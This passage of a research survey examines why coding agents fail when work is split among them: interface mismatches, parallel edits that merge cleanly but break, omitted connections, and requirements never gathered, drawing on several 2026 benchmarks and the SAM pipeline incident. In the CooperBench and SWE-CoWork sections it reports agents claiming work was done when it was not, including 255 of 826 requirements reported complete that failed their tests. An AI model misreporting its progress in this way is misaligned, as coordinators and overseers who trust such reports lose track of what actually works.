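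The researcher defends the preferences as realistic because companies do give their agents different instructions and coding conventions, which is a fair point about how mismatches can arise. The researcher also argues that the preferences don't explain the gap, because it persists when the constructor is visible. But the preferences were still in place in that case, so the result doesn't rule them out.

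### Detecting and repairing the mismatches

Agents' code often shows which data structures they chose, so a program can compare those choices before anyone runs the combined class. The researcher built a detector for conflicts such as a variable that is a list in one half and a dictionary in the other. A task counted as a failure if the combined class passed fewer than half of its tests.

At the barest level, the detector flagged 30 tasks, of which 29 had failed, so its precision (the share of warnings that were correct) was 96.7%. It caught 29 of the 43 failures, a recall of 67.4%. With full descriptions, precision fell to 43.5% and recall to 55.6%. Across all four levels, precision was 75.0% and recall was 62.9%.

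The high precision at the barest level is less impressive given that 43 of the 51 tasks failed there. Flagging every task would have given a precision of 84%. With full descriptions, only 18 tasks failed, and flagging every task would have given a precision of 35%. This kind of comparison also misses some failures. For example, two agents might both use dictionaries but store the same information under different keys.

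The researcher then tested whether another agent could repair the mismatches. It received both halves of a class and had to write a working version. The experiment covered 53 tasks and varied whether the merging agent saw the full specification and the detector's report:

| What the merging agent received with the two halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Signatures only | 52.7% |
| Signatures and conflict report | 52.7% |
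| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification and conflict report | 82.3% |

A single agent with the full specification scored 88.3% on the same tasks. The researcher concluded that a full specification is enough to repair a failed combination and that conflict reports add nothing.

A simpler explanation is that the merging agent ignored most of the existing code and rewrote the class. With the full specification, it did about as well as a single agent starting from scratch. With only signatures, it scored 52.7%, close to the 55.8% that a single agent scored in the main experiment. The two halves therefore seem to have made little difference. Measuring how much of their code survived in the merged class would have helped test this explanation.

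If the merging agent did start from scratch, the result is weak evidence about repairing large programs. One agent can rewrite a class with a handful of methods, but when a program is too large for that, someone has to keep most of the existing parts and change only what doesn't fit.

The repair experiment's starting point is oddly low. Joining the halves directly, without a merging agent, passed 0% of the tests, but in the main experiment, pairs with the same opposing preferences and the barest specification passed 24.6%.

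For the student class, the researcher attributes the failure of every test to one agent's dictionary code crashing on the other agent's lists. But the methods that use lists should still work with a constructor that creates lists, so the crash can't explain all the failures.

The agents' code for that class suggests another reason. Both agents called the class "Unknown" instead of "AssessmentSystem". One also wrote a method that adds a student using an identifier and a name, while the specification requires a name, a grade and a major. A test that creates an AssessmentSystem and adds a student with those three values would fail whichever data structure the agents chose. The zero therefore probably comes at least partly from a problem with how the experiment produced or joined the halves. If other tasks had the same problem, the merging agent had even more reason to start again.

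The finding about conflict reports is also limited in scope. At the least detailed level, the merging agent learned from the report that one half used a list and the other a dictionary, but not which was right. A report is more useful when the agents have already agreed on an answer.

Xue and colleagues built a system that works this way. Before agents write a module (a separate file of code), they record its interface. When an agent submits the module, a program compares it with the recorded interface. If the two conflict, the program rejects the module and reports which item is wrong. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, this check found at least one violation in 54% of 104 tasks. Recording and checking interfaces reduced the agents' token use by 13.2%.

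This comparison measures cost, so it doesn't show how many of the mismatches would have remained in the finished program, but it suggests that early reports can save work. Xue and colleagues estimate that agent teams without this system used 22.2% of their tokens to redo work because of incompatible decisions at the borders between modules. The figure is approximate because they used a language model to classify the agents' activity. The check also has the usual limits of a type checker, and would accept a price in cents where the interface was meant to use euros.

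### How often agents disagree without being told to

Agents produce similar mismatches without planted preferences. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests for changes to the same program. In some tasks, the changes had to share an interface. A mismatch could arise if, for example, one agent wrote a function that returns a list while the other wrote code that expects a dictionary from it.

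On these tasks, a single agent using Claude Opus 4.8 completed both requests 86% of the time. Two agents that didn't know about each other succeeded 57% of the time. Across six combinations of other models and agent software, the average success rate fell from 72% with one agent to 53% with two. In 53% of the failures with Claude, the two changes merged cleanly but were inconsistent in a name, a function signature or the structure of the data.

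These figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary work, because Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that required a shared interface and told each agent only about its own request. They also don't show whether each change was correct on its own. A single integration test checked both changes together, so an agent could also have failed by misunderstanding its own request.

When a main agent plans the work, missing interface agreements seem to be less of a problem. Li and colleagues examined 1,062 runs in which a main agent could create helpers and identified 804 coordination failures. The agents lacked an agreed interface in only five of these.

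One of the five came from a task to rebuild a Python library for handling files. A helper wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, but another helper's tests expected text such as "755". Other tests expected different function signatures. The first combined test run had nine failures, and the main agent corrected the mismatches.

The count may be low partly because main agents set out the interface in advance, as Kimi Code did when it rebuilt seqtk. Many runs also had more basic problems. The two most common were creating so many helpers that they used up the available time, and stopping helpers before they had finished. Mismatches are less likely to appear in a program with half its parts missing.

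### The same errors from a single agent

Giving all the work to one agent doesn't eliminate mismatches. *When Agents Implement Systems* (Madduru, 2026) describes a long session in which one Claude agent followed a detailed specification to build a data system with several parts. The system stored a network of items, searched it, imported new documents and drew the network on a screen. Madduru lists five defects that the agent introduced and later fixed.

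The clearest mismatch was between the code that looked up part of the network and the code that drew it. Suppose Ann has a link to Bob, and Carol has a link to Ann. When asked for Ann's connections, the lookup code would return both links but leave Carol off the list of people, because it found people by following only outgoing links. The drawing software crashed when a link included someone who wasn't on the list.

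Each list had the correct type, so a type checker had no error to report. The existing tests checked the links but not whether the people at both ends were present. The agent then repeated the mistake where the system offered the same lookup over the network. The agent finally added a test of the rule that connects the two lists.

Another defect came from two pieces of code that both adjusted label size. To keep text the same size on the screen, the agent's code divided the label size by the zoom level, and the drawing code then multiplied it by the zoom level. But the agent's code also applied a minimum size before the multiplication. With a normal size of 12 and a minimum of 2, a label at zoom level 3 would become 4 and then 12, as intended. At zoom level 20, it would become 0.6, the minimum would raise it to 2, and the drawing code would enlarge it to 40. Only an automatic comparison of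 screenshots revealed the problem.

A third defect was that the system looked for its configuration file relative to the folder it was started from, so it worked when started in the usual way but failed when started from elsewhere. Of the remaining two defects, one created duplicate records when the import ran twice, because the system gave each record a random identifier. The other made processing slow, because the system made network requests one at a time.

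Five defects from one session can't show how often a single agent makes such errors, or whether two agents would have made more. But the agent that wrote the faulty lookup had access to the code on both sides, so hidden information can't fully explain mismatches. No check covered the two lists together. Such a check would have failed as soon as Carol's link appeared without Carol.

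## Agents working in parallel on conflicting assumptions

Agents that work at the same time usually start from the same version of a program. Each agent's knowledge of the rest of the program then goes out of date as the others make changes. An agent can write code that is correct for the version it read but fails once the agents' changes are merged.

### How two sound changes break each other

Xia and colleagues give an example from Django, which has a function called phone2numeric that turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The failure develops in four steps:

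1. Two agents each receive their own copy of the code.
2. The first agent renames the function phone_to_numeric, and its tests pass.
3. The second agent adds a new function, phone2numeric_clean, which removes spaces and hyphens from a number and then calls phone2numeric. Its tests pass too, because its copy still has the old name.
4. Git merges the two changes. The new function now calls a name that no longer exists, so it crashes.

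At the last step, Git compares each agent's version with the version they both started from. If only one agent edited a passage, Git keeps that edit. Here one agent edited the old function and the other added a new function elsewhere, so Git keeps both edits and reports no conflict. Git doesn't check that each call matches an existing function.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. The first is textual conflict, which Git detects. The second is build conflict, where the merged program doesn't compile. The rename would cause a build conflict in a language such as Java, but in Python the error would appear only when the call runs. The third is semantic conflict, where the merged program compiles and runs but does the wrong thing.

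Another example from Xia and colleagues is semantic. A shop's program reads prices from a database. One agent speeds it up by caching each price, and changes the existing update function to delete the cached copy when it changes a price. The other agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. After the merge, a customer looks up an item at 100, the shop cuts the price to 80 with the new function, and the next customer still sees 100 because the new function doesn't delete the cached copy.

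Rerunning both agents' tests on the merged code would catch the rename but could easily miss the stale price. A test that updates a price in bulk and then reads it would pass, because the cache is still empty and the price comes from the database. To catch the error, a test would have to read the price, update it in bulk and read it again. The second agent had no reason to write such a test, because its copy of the program had no cache.

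Programmers had this problem long before agents did. In an example from *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023), a method for cleaning up text makes two calls that each tidy the spaces. Two developers notice the redundancy, and each deletes a different call. Either deletion alone is harmless, but the merged program doesn't tidy the spaces at all. *RefFilter* (2025) uses the term "interference" for cases like this, in which the merged program loses behaviour that one of the changes introduced or that both had left as it was.

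Xia and colleagues tested how often this kind of failure occurs when a language model writes the code. They wrote scripts that renamed each of 12 Django functions, gave it a new required argument or changed what it returned. GPT-5.5, which couldn't see the scripted change, wrote new code that called the function. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs, although Git reported no conflicts. When the model received an accurate message about the change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

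The 97% failure rate came from a task that required the model to call the function the script changed, so it doesn't describe ordinary work. The 417 pairs of past Django changes described earlier produced interference in only one of 834 runs. But that rate is probably too low for unreviewed work, because those changes had already been through review and the researchers kept only pairs whose original versions merged cleanly.

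### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether agents can avoid such failures by talking to each other. The benchmark has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task gives two agents one feature each to add to the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines in one or two files.

The features come in 34 pools, and every pair within a pool makes a task, so a pool of six features gives 15 tasks. For each pool, the researchers wrote a single solution that implements every feature and passes all the tests. The features within a pool are therefore compatible, but they usually affect the same code. In 77.3% of the tasks, merging the reference solutions for the two features produces a conflict.

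Each agent worked in a separate workspace and saw only the description of its own feature. It could take up to 100 actions, including sending messages, which the other agent received at its next step. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes. If an ordinary Git merge didn't produce a working result, they tried keeping both agents' lines wherever they conflicted, and then used a small language model trained to clean up trivial conflicts. A task counted as a success only if the merged code passed both features' tests.

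For comparison, a single agent implemented both features. The success rates below come from the counts that Khatua and colleagues list for each model:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

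The paper's two headline figures, 50% and 30%, compare two agents with one agent doing the same work. The 50% refers to the leading models, which succeeded on about 25% of tasks when working in pairs, roughly half their rate when working alone. The 30% is meant to be the average drop across all five models. It looks too low, because the listed counts give an overall drop of 46%, and the researchers' own difficulty-adjusted calculation gives 41%.

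In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. None of these percentages equals a whole number of tasks out of 46, so they must be averages or come from different numbers of tasks.

Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent brings another feature that has to pass. If the features succeed or fail independently, a success rate of 68.6% for two features implies 57% for three and 47% for four. If instead each pair of agents has an independent 68.6% chance of being compatible, the rates would be 32% for three agents (three pairs) and 10% for four (six pairs). The measured rates lie between these two predictions, so adding agents seems to lower the success rate more than the extra features alone would explain.

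### Agreeing on where to edit

Khatua and colleagues also ran the tasks without letting the agents message each other, and the success rates hardly changed. GPT-5 scored 27.9% either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 27.3% without messages and 25.9% with them, even though agents that could send messages spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging.

The messages did prevent merge conflicts. With ordinary Git merges alone, GPT-5 would have succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. Keeping both agents' lines in a conflict removed this advantage, so a crude automatic rule could have resolved many of the conflicts that the agents avoided by talking.

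Khatua and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing on who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). In one task, both agents had to extend a function in Jinja, a library for generating web pages. The function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add a setting, off by default, that treats "CA" and "ca" as different groups. The other had to add a setting that reverses the order of the groups.

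The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent added both settings itself and reported that the first setting was on by default. The first agent had mentioned the correct default, but neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

The agents' instructions probably contributed to this. The prompt required them to prevent merge conflicts, give exact line ranges and coordinate line by line, but it had no instruction to agree on defaults, data formats or behaviour. The experiment shows that agents with these instructions neglected semantic coordination, but it is weaker evidence that they were incapable of it.

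To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent explained what it was doing, but the other worked as if that code wouldn't exist. In one run, both agents announced their changes to the same file, and the merge still failed because one of them ignored the other's plan.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't see the other workspace, so it had no way to verify the report.
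- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange the information they needed. For instance, one asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 runs, so the ranking could easily change in a larger sample. The categories also omit ordinary programming mistakes. Even the best model failed about half the tasks when it worked alone, so some of the 50 runs might have failed despite perfect coordination.

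### What the benchmark leaves open

CooperBench doesn't measure how often parallel agents fail in everyday work. The researchers chose tasks for their potential for conflict, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026). Two agents given unrelated features would probably conflict far less often. The tasks also overlap heavily, since the same feature appears in many pairs. Jinja alone accounts for 135 of the 652 tasks.

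The benchmark also counts a merge that can't be completed as a failure. That is reasonable for measuring teamwork, but Git reports such a conflict immediately, and a person or another agent could resolve it. Failures after a clean merge are more dangerous because nothing draws attention to them. The overall success rates don't distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

Those rates also don't show whether each agent's own change was sound. In the version presented at the COLM conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could implement its own feature when working alone. Working together, the best models still failed about half of these tasks. The same version reports that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, compared with 3 out of 10 for agents, so work split this way can succeed.

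Results on the benchmark have improved since the January version, which tested models that are now old. In May, the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published results for GPT-5.5 running in Codex. One agent passed 56% of tasks, and two agents with a shared Git repository passed 51%. A team in which one agent led and combined the work passed 61% or 62%, depending on the setup. The gap between one agent and two equal partners was about 5 percentage points, down from about 20 with GPT-5. But the model, the agent software and the agents' access to each other's code had all changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

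Most of the remaining failures were easy to notice. In 72% of the failures with two equal partners, no tests could run because the combined change didn't apply or the program crashed while loading. In about a third of all pairs, the two agents had copied each other's work so thoroughly that they submitted identical code, which often contained only one of the two features.

Other results show that the gap depends heavily on the agents' software and tools. On a sample of 50 tasks with different agent software, CooperBench reports 56% for one agent, 42% for two equal partners and 58% for a team with a leader. *Relic* (2026) describes a system for organising groups of agents and compares setups using Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks. A single agent passed 26, while two partners passed 13 with the benchmark's standard setup and 28 with Relic.

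On the larger benchmark, *Relic* reports 79.1% for its own pairs, compared with 59.1% for the best published pairs of equal partners. Both percentages cover only 469 of the 652 tasks, because Relic's developers excluded those they considered broken. If they were right about the other 183, faults in the benchmark had lowered many of the earlier scores.

According to Stanford HAI, the CooperBench researchers believe that agents will need training in collaboration, not just better prompts. The later results show that reorganising the work can close much of the gap without retraining the model. But a leader that combines everyone's code partly avoids the problem, because one agent again sees both changes.

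### Newer agents still miss each other's messages

The experiment by Mediratta and colleagues separates coordination from programming ability more clearly. Besides tasks with a shared interface, it includes pairs of requests that require different changes to the same code. For example, one developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, while another wants it in descending order. A single program can do both, but merging two separate solutions doesn't produce a program that does.

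On these tasks, a single agent using Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests 62% of the time, while two agents unaware of each other did so 16% of the time. When agents could run the tests used for grading, the single agent's success rate rose to 98%. The two agents, each with the correct tests for its own request, reached only 38%, so good local checks helped but still left them far behind the single agent.

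In 58% of the failures the researchers examined from the parallel runs, both changes passed their own tests, but no way of merging them worked. Git reported a conflict in nearly all of these cases. On the tasks with a shared interface, by contrast, just over half of the failures were the clean merges with mismatched interfaces described earlier.

The agents' messages were more relevant than those in CooperBench. On the tasks with competing edits, 88% of conversations dealt with the relevant code, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But the agents checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work, so they left about a third unread and read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. Messaging raised the success rate from 16% to between 20% and 32%, depending on the channel and instructions.

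Two other arrangements did much better. The agents succeeded 56% of the time when each received the full text of the other's request as well as a message channel, and 54% of the time when they worked one after the other, so that the second could see the first one's code. Both rates are close to the single agent's 62%, which suggests the agents could often reconcile the requests if they had the right information early enough.

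### Conflicts among real pull requests

All these experiments use tasks chosen to make changes interact. For evidence from ordinary projects, researchers have studied pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's main code. Agents now submit them in large numbers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tried merging 107,026 agent pull requests into their projects' main code and found textual conflicts in 27.67% of them. Larger pull requests conflicted more often, with a rate of about 10% for those that typically changed two lines and nearly 30% for those that typically changed about 25.

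The overall rate is probably too high for agents' work in general, because the sample contains only pull requests that were still open or that maintainers had closed without merging. These made up less than a sixth of the original collection. The conflicting change in the main code could also have come from a human developer.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik examined 33,596 agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. They then tried merging one such pair from each of several hundred projects. Pairs from the same product, such as two from Codex, conflicted 19.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for pairs from different products.

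The two kinds of pair came from different projects, so different products don't necessarily work together worse. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared both kinds within the same 60 projects. The rates were 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.078). Mixed pairs made up only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs.

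The follow-up also found that 79 of the 167 conflicts arose between pull requests that shared no edited files. This can happen when they start from different versions of the main code. Suppose one agent starts from the March version and another from the May version. Git compares both with March, the latest version they share, so it counts everything the project changed between March and May among the second agent's changes. Any of those changes can conflict with the first agent's work.

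Subramanian and colleagues managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting version, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Counting textual conflicts can therefore overstate how often the agents' own changes conflict, and giving agents separate files doesn't prevent conflicts if some of them work from old code.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik describe their rates of textual conflict as a lower bound, since some of the pairs that merged cleanly may have had build or semantic conflicts. That is true for all kinds of conflict combined, but the rates set no minimum for semantic conflicts alone, because Git's check doesn't detect them. Estimating how often semantic conflicts occur would require running tests on the pairs that merged cleanly, and both studies of paired pull requests checked only for textual conflicts.

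## Connections and changes that no subtask delivers

Some assembled results fail because no subtask covers a necessary piece of work, such as passing on the total for the invoice in the online shop. Each part still meets its guarantees, but together those guarantees aren't enough to achieve the goal. Git reports no conflict because the missing code doesn't overlap with any other change.

More local tests won't catch work that no subtask includes, because each agent tests only the work it was given. To catch it, someone has to compare the assigned subtasks with the goal or run the whole program.

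### The SAM pipeline

SAM is an open-source platform for running coding agents on a user's own cloud servers. Agents write most of its code, while its creator, Raph, steers the design and reviews their pull requests. Raph's *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work* describes an omission that went unnoticed until February 2026.

The new feature was supposed to let a user describe a task, such as fixing a login bug, and have Claude Code carry it out unsupervised. The work spanned eight pull requests, each with its own scope and tests. An automatic reviewer examined each one, and all the tests passed, including 828 for the web interface.

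On 28 February, Raph submitted the first real task to the finished pipeline, which went through these steps:

1. It created a task and linked it to a chat.
2. It chose a server and prepared it.
3. It created a workspace on the server.
4. It received a message that the workspace was ready.
5. It created an "agent session" on the server.
6. It marked the task as in progress.

Then nothing happened, and the logs showed no errors. About thirty minutes later, Raph opened the workspace and found Claude Code waiting for its first message.

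The problem was in step 5. The pipeline called createAgentSessionOnNode, which asked the server to create a session. The server recorded the session in memory but didn't start Claude Code until a browser connected, and the first instruction had to come from that browser. This worked when users opened a workspace to chat with an agent, but the new feature was for tasks that nobody was watching. Claude Code probably wasn't even running until Raph opened the workspace.

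Raph reconstructs what four of the subtasks took for granted:

| Subtask | What it covered | What it left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Running the steps | Creating the agent session | The server would handle the rest |
| Server interface | Documenting what the server's functions already did | Any new behaviour |
| Chat | Saving the task description for display in the browser | The agent would get the description elsewhere |
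| Web interface | Displaying messages | The backend would deliver the instructions |

The omission overlaps with a conflict of assumptions, since the first subtask relied on the server to do something it didn't do. Comparing that assumption with the server's behaviour would have exposed the gap, but the project's documents made the mistake easy. The specification required the task description to become the first message in the chat, and saving it for the browser met that requirement. The specification didn't explain how the description would reach Claude Code. Another document described the intended design, in which the server started the agent with the description as its prompt, but nobody had compared that design with the code. The function's name was also misleading, and Raph thinks "registerAgentSession" would have made the gap obvious.

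The repair added a second request, which starts Claude Code and gives it the task description. The pipeline now sends this request after registering the session. The server also stores the agent's messages so that a user who connects later can see them. The change took about 629 lines in 17 files, enough work to have been its own subtask.

Raph's project now requires developers to trace the main data from the user's input to the final output and identify the code that performs each step. If they can't find the code for a step, they treat that step as missing. Traub's reviewing agent found mismatched interfaces in much the same way, but tracing is especially useful for finding omissions because it starts from the goal rather than the existing parts.

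### Do agents make omissions more likely?

Raph acknowledges that an ordinary integration test would have caught the fault, but argues that agents make such faults more likely than human programmers do. Agents build what the specification describes without questioning its gaps. They also write many tests for each part, which makes a feature look better tested than it is. And they start each task with no memory of earlier problems.

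These explanations are plausible, but the incident is weak evidence for them because there was no human team to compare with. Raph also missed the gap when he reviewed the pull requests. The older version of the pipeline had the same gap, so splitting the work into eight parts didn't create it. An agent researched the code and helped Raph write the account, so the diagnosis is partly a model's.

Human teams also leave connections unmade. For a long time, the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators didn't know that the spacecraft was sending correct figures to Earth. One incident isn't enough to tell whether agents do this more often.

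### Finding every place that needs a change

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents complete changes that affect several repositories. A repository holds the code and history of one project, and related projects often need matching changes. The benchmark has 120 tasks based on real changes, half bug fixes and half new features. Two repositories need changes in 107 of the tasks, and three in the other 13.

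A single agent receives the whole request and a workspace that can also contain up to 20 related repositories. It has to work out which ones to change. Hidden tests check each repository that needed a change, and the agent succeeds only if all the tests pass.

The best of seven configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, solved 42.5% of the tasks and completed at least one repository in 83.33% of them. The gap between these figures doesn't show that coordination adds difficulty beyond having to complete more than one repository. On the tasks with two repositories, the agent completed 63% of the individual repositories. If success in one were independent of success in the other, it would have completed both about 40% of the time, and it actually did so 43% of the time.

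The reasons for failure are more informative. Two of the researchers independently classified the failed runs, agreeing on 91% of them. An agent could miss a necessary change, recognise it but never make it, or edit every necessary repository and still fail:

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Missed a change | Recognised but not made | Edited all, still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 42.5% | 37.7% | 2.9% | 59.4% |
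| Qwen 3.8 Max in Claude Code | 37.5% | 21.3% | 5.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 35.0% | 25.6% | 6.4% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code | 32.5% | 30.9% | 1.2% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code | 26.7% | 30.7% | 8.0% | 61.4% |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 20.0% | 30.2% | 9.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code | 10.8% | 37.4% | 52.3% | 10.3% |

The last three columns are shares of each configuration's failures.

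One task required the same new rule in three libraries, written for Go, Python and Ruby, that send data to Sentry, an error-monitoring service. The agent decided that "the target is the Go SDK" and used the Python code only for reference. Its Go library passed all 14 tests of the new behaviour, while the other two libraries passed none of their 35. The researchers had those 35 tests because they knew which repositories the original developers had changed. The agent had no reason to write them because it didn't think Python and Ruby were part of the task.

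A task involving the Godot game engine resembles the SAM case. The agent correctly identified a fault in the Godot code that called a library, Native. It added the necessary function to Native but didn't change the Godot code, so nothing called the new function. Native passed all 11 of its tests, but Godot failed its only test.

Gemini often identified the necessary work but didn't start it. In one task, a client had to compress its messages and a server had to accept them. Gemini planned both changes and made 113 calls to read or search the code, but implemented neither. This kind of failure is easy to spot because the agent hasn't changed any code.

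For the best configuration, the two kinds of omission account for 28 of 69 failures. The true number is probably higher, because an agent can edit every repository and still leave out a necessary change in one of them. In another Sentry task, the agent stopped the Python library from overwriting users' tracing data in web requests, but not in Celery, a tool for background jobs. Wang and colleagues count this run among those that edited every repository and still failed.

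### When both sides make the same mistake

Connected parts can still fail to meet the request if they share the same mistake. One task involved Sentry and Symbolicator, a service that makes the names in Sentry's error reports readable. The request called for a new field containing a structured description of an error, with its type and, optionally, the module it came from. The agent made both the sender and the receiver use a single piece of text instead.

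The agent's 18 local tests of Symbolicator passed. A helper used in the integration tests left the new field at its default value, and another test filled in the text directly, so none of these tests checked the required structure. When the hidden tests sent a structured error, Symbolicator rejected it because it expected text. Symbolicator passed one of its six tests of the new behaviour, while the other two repositories in the task passed theirs.

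The agent's sender and receiver could have exchanged messages successfully, and a program that compared the two interfaces would have found no mismatch. But neither matched the request, so this isn't strictly an integration gap. Integration tests can miss this kind of error when the same agent writes the code and the tests, because it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Catching the error required a test based on the original request.

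Sometimes the two sides should behave differently. In a task for gRPC, a system that lets programs call one another over a network, the Java side had to send only positive time limits, while the Go side still had to accept zero because older programs might send it. Applying the same rule to both sides would have broken one of these requirements.

### One agent for all the repositories, or one for each

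Wang and colleagues also tested whether dividing the work by repository would help. They compared a joint arrangement, in which one agent saw the whole workspace, with a separate arrangement, in which each repository that needed changes got its own agent. Each separate agent received the full request but saw only its own repository. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on the 89 tasks whose wording suited both arrangements.

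| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both arrangements succeeded | 24 |
| Only the joint arrangement succeeded | 12 |
| Only the separate arrangement succeeded | 8 |
| Neither succeeded | 45 |

The joint arrangement solved 36 tasks and the separate one solved 32. Only the joint arrangement solved 12 of the tasks, and only the separate one solved 8 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Separate agents solved more of the 29 bug fixes (13 against 10) and fewer of the 60 features (19 against 26), but Wang and colleagues warn against generalising from this. The separate arrangement also had a larger total budget, since each agent could use as much as the single agent, and it made about three times as many requests to the model.

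Separate agents often completed work that the joint agent had omitted. They completed 12 of the 20 failed repositories that the joint agent had left untouched, but only 5 of the 53 that it had edited unsuccessfully. In the Sentry task with three libraries, separate agents finished all three. In another task, the joint agent recognised that two libraries for building web pages needed repairs but stopped after fixing one, while separate agents fixed both.

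However, the researchers had already decided which repositories needed an agent, which solves much of the omission problem. If a main agent had divided the Sentry task itself and identified only Go as relevant, it would have created one subtask and still left out Python and Ruby. The experiment shows that a complete list of subtasks helps agents finish them, but not that agents can produce such a list themselves.

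Agents working separately also had less information. In a task for Ansible, a system for automating computer management, one program had to collect records from another. The joint agent read the other program's code and used its actual table and a field called "started_at". The separate agent couldn't see that code, so it guessed a different table and a field called "started". In a Symfony task, two repositories had to implement the same behaviour for web applications. The joint agent compared its two versions and corrected a difference between them, while the separate agents left errors in both.

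In *CrossSWE*, a newer benchmark, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) give agents more help with finding the necessary changes by providing only the repositories that need them and describing the behaviour required across those repositories. They also verified that each of the 171 tasks needs all its changes. For a task spanning two repositories, they ran the tests with neither change, with each change alone and with both, and kept the task only if the tests passed with both and failed otherwise.

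The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.48% of these tasks. Inconsistency between repositories was the main cause of 44.2% of its failures and 41.2% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Incomplete implementations were the main cause of 29.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's failures. Mismatches may therefore become the larger problem once agents know where to work, although the two benchmarks use different tasks, models and categories.

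Chen and colleagues also created easier versions of the tasks in which only one repository needed a change. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.55% of these, 6 points more than the joint tasks, and the researchers attribute the difference to the demands of joint work. The difference is not by itself evidence that coordination is especially difficult, because two independent attempts with a 64.55% success rate would both succeed only 42% of the time. The model did much better than that on the joint tasks, perhaps because a task that is easy on one side is often easy on the other.

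### Requirements that agents never learn or never deliver

In all these tasks, the agent starts with a written request. Employees often have to ask colleagues what is required, and requirements can be left out at this stage too. If nobody tells an agent that a refund should also return the item to the shop's stock, the agent will write neither the code for this nor a test.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a test of eleven models on 101 programming assignments in a simulated company. Each agent received a short briefing and had to gather the remaining requirements from workplace records and 26 simulated colleagues. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026).

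The assignments were large, with reference solutions that added an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. An assignment counted as complete only if every test passed. As with Vero's proofs, this standard produces low scores even when most of the work is good.

The researchers gave two of the models all the requirements at the start to separate the effect of missing information from other problems. GPT-6 Astra then passed nearly 79% of the tests, up from 63%, but still completed only 8 assignments. Missing information therefore explains a good part of the failed tests, but supplying it didn't increase the number of completed assignments.

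A closer look at Claude Opus 5.5 found losses at several stages:

- **Learning the requirements.** On average, 93% of its first questions about an item went to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases.
- **Implementing them.** Among the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent knew about.
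- **Reporting the result.** The agent reported 826 requirements as complete, and 255 of these (31%) failed their tests.

The 56% doesn't measure failed integration, because it doesn't distinguish between an agent that wrote one part incorrectly and an agent that wrote two sound parts that didn't work together. The reporting errors matter for split work because a coordinator that relied on such reports would start joining unfinished parts.

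The results also bear on Raph's claim that agents don't question gaps. Opus asked questions, usually of the right colleague, but often failed to pursue the answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent no messages on average and learned about 2% of the requirements its colleagues held. Models differ in their tendency to ask, but this comparison doesn't show whether human programmers would have missed fewer requirements. The study also used one language model to simulate the colleagues and another to classify the agents' behaviour.

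Raph's point about memory is harder to settle, because giving agents a project's history doesn't guarantee that they use it well. *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) reports that agents taking over a project with its full interaction history delivered the complete change only 4.95% of the time. None of the six configurations produced a fully correct set of current requirements. Supplying the correct requirements raised the rate of complete delivery only to 8.11%. In that condition, 96.4% of the programs built successfully and 91% passed the tests of existing behaviour, but only 9% passed the tests of the requested change, which shows that a project's old tests can keep passing when the new work is missing or wrong.

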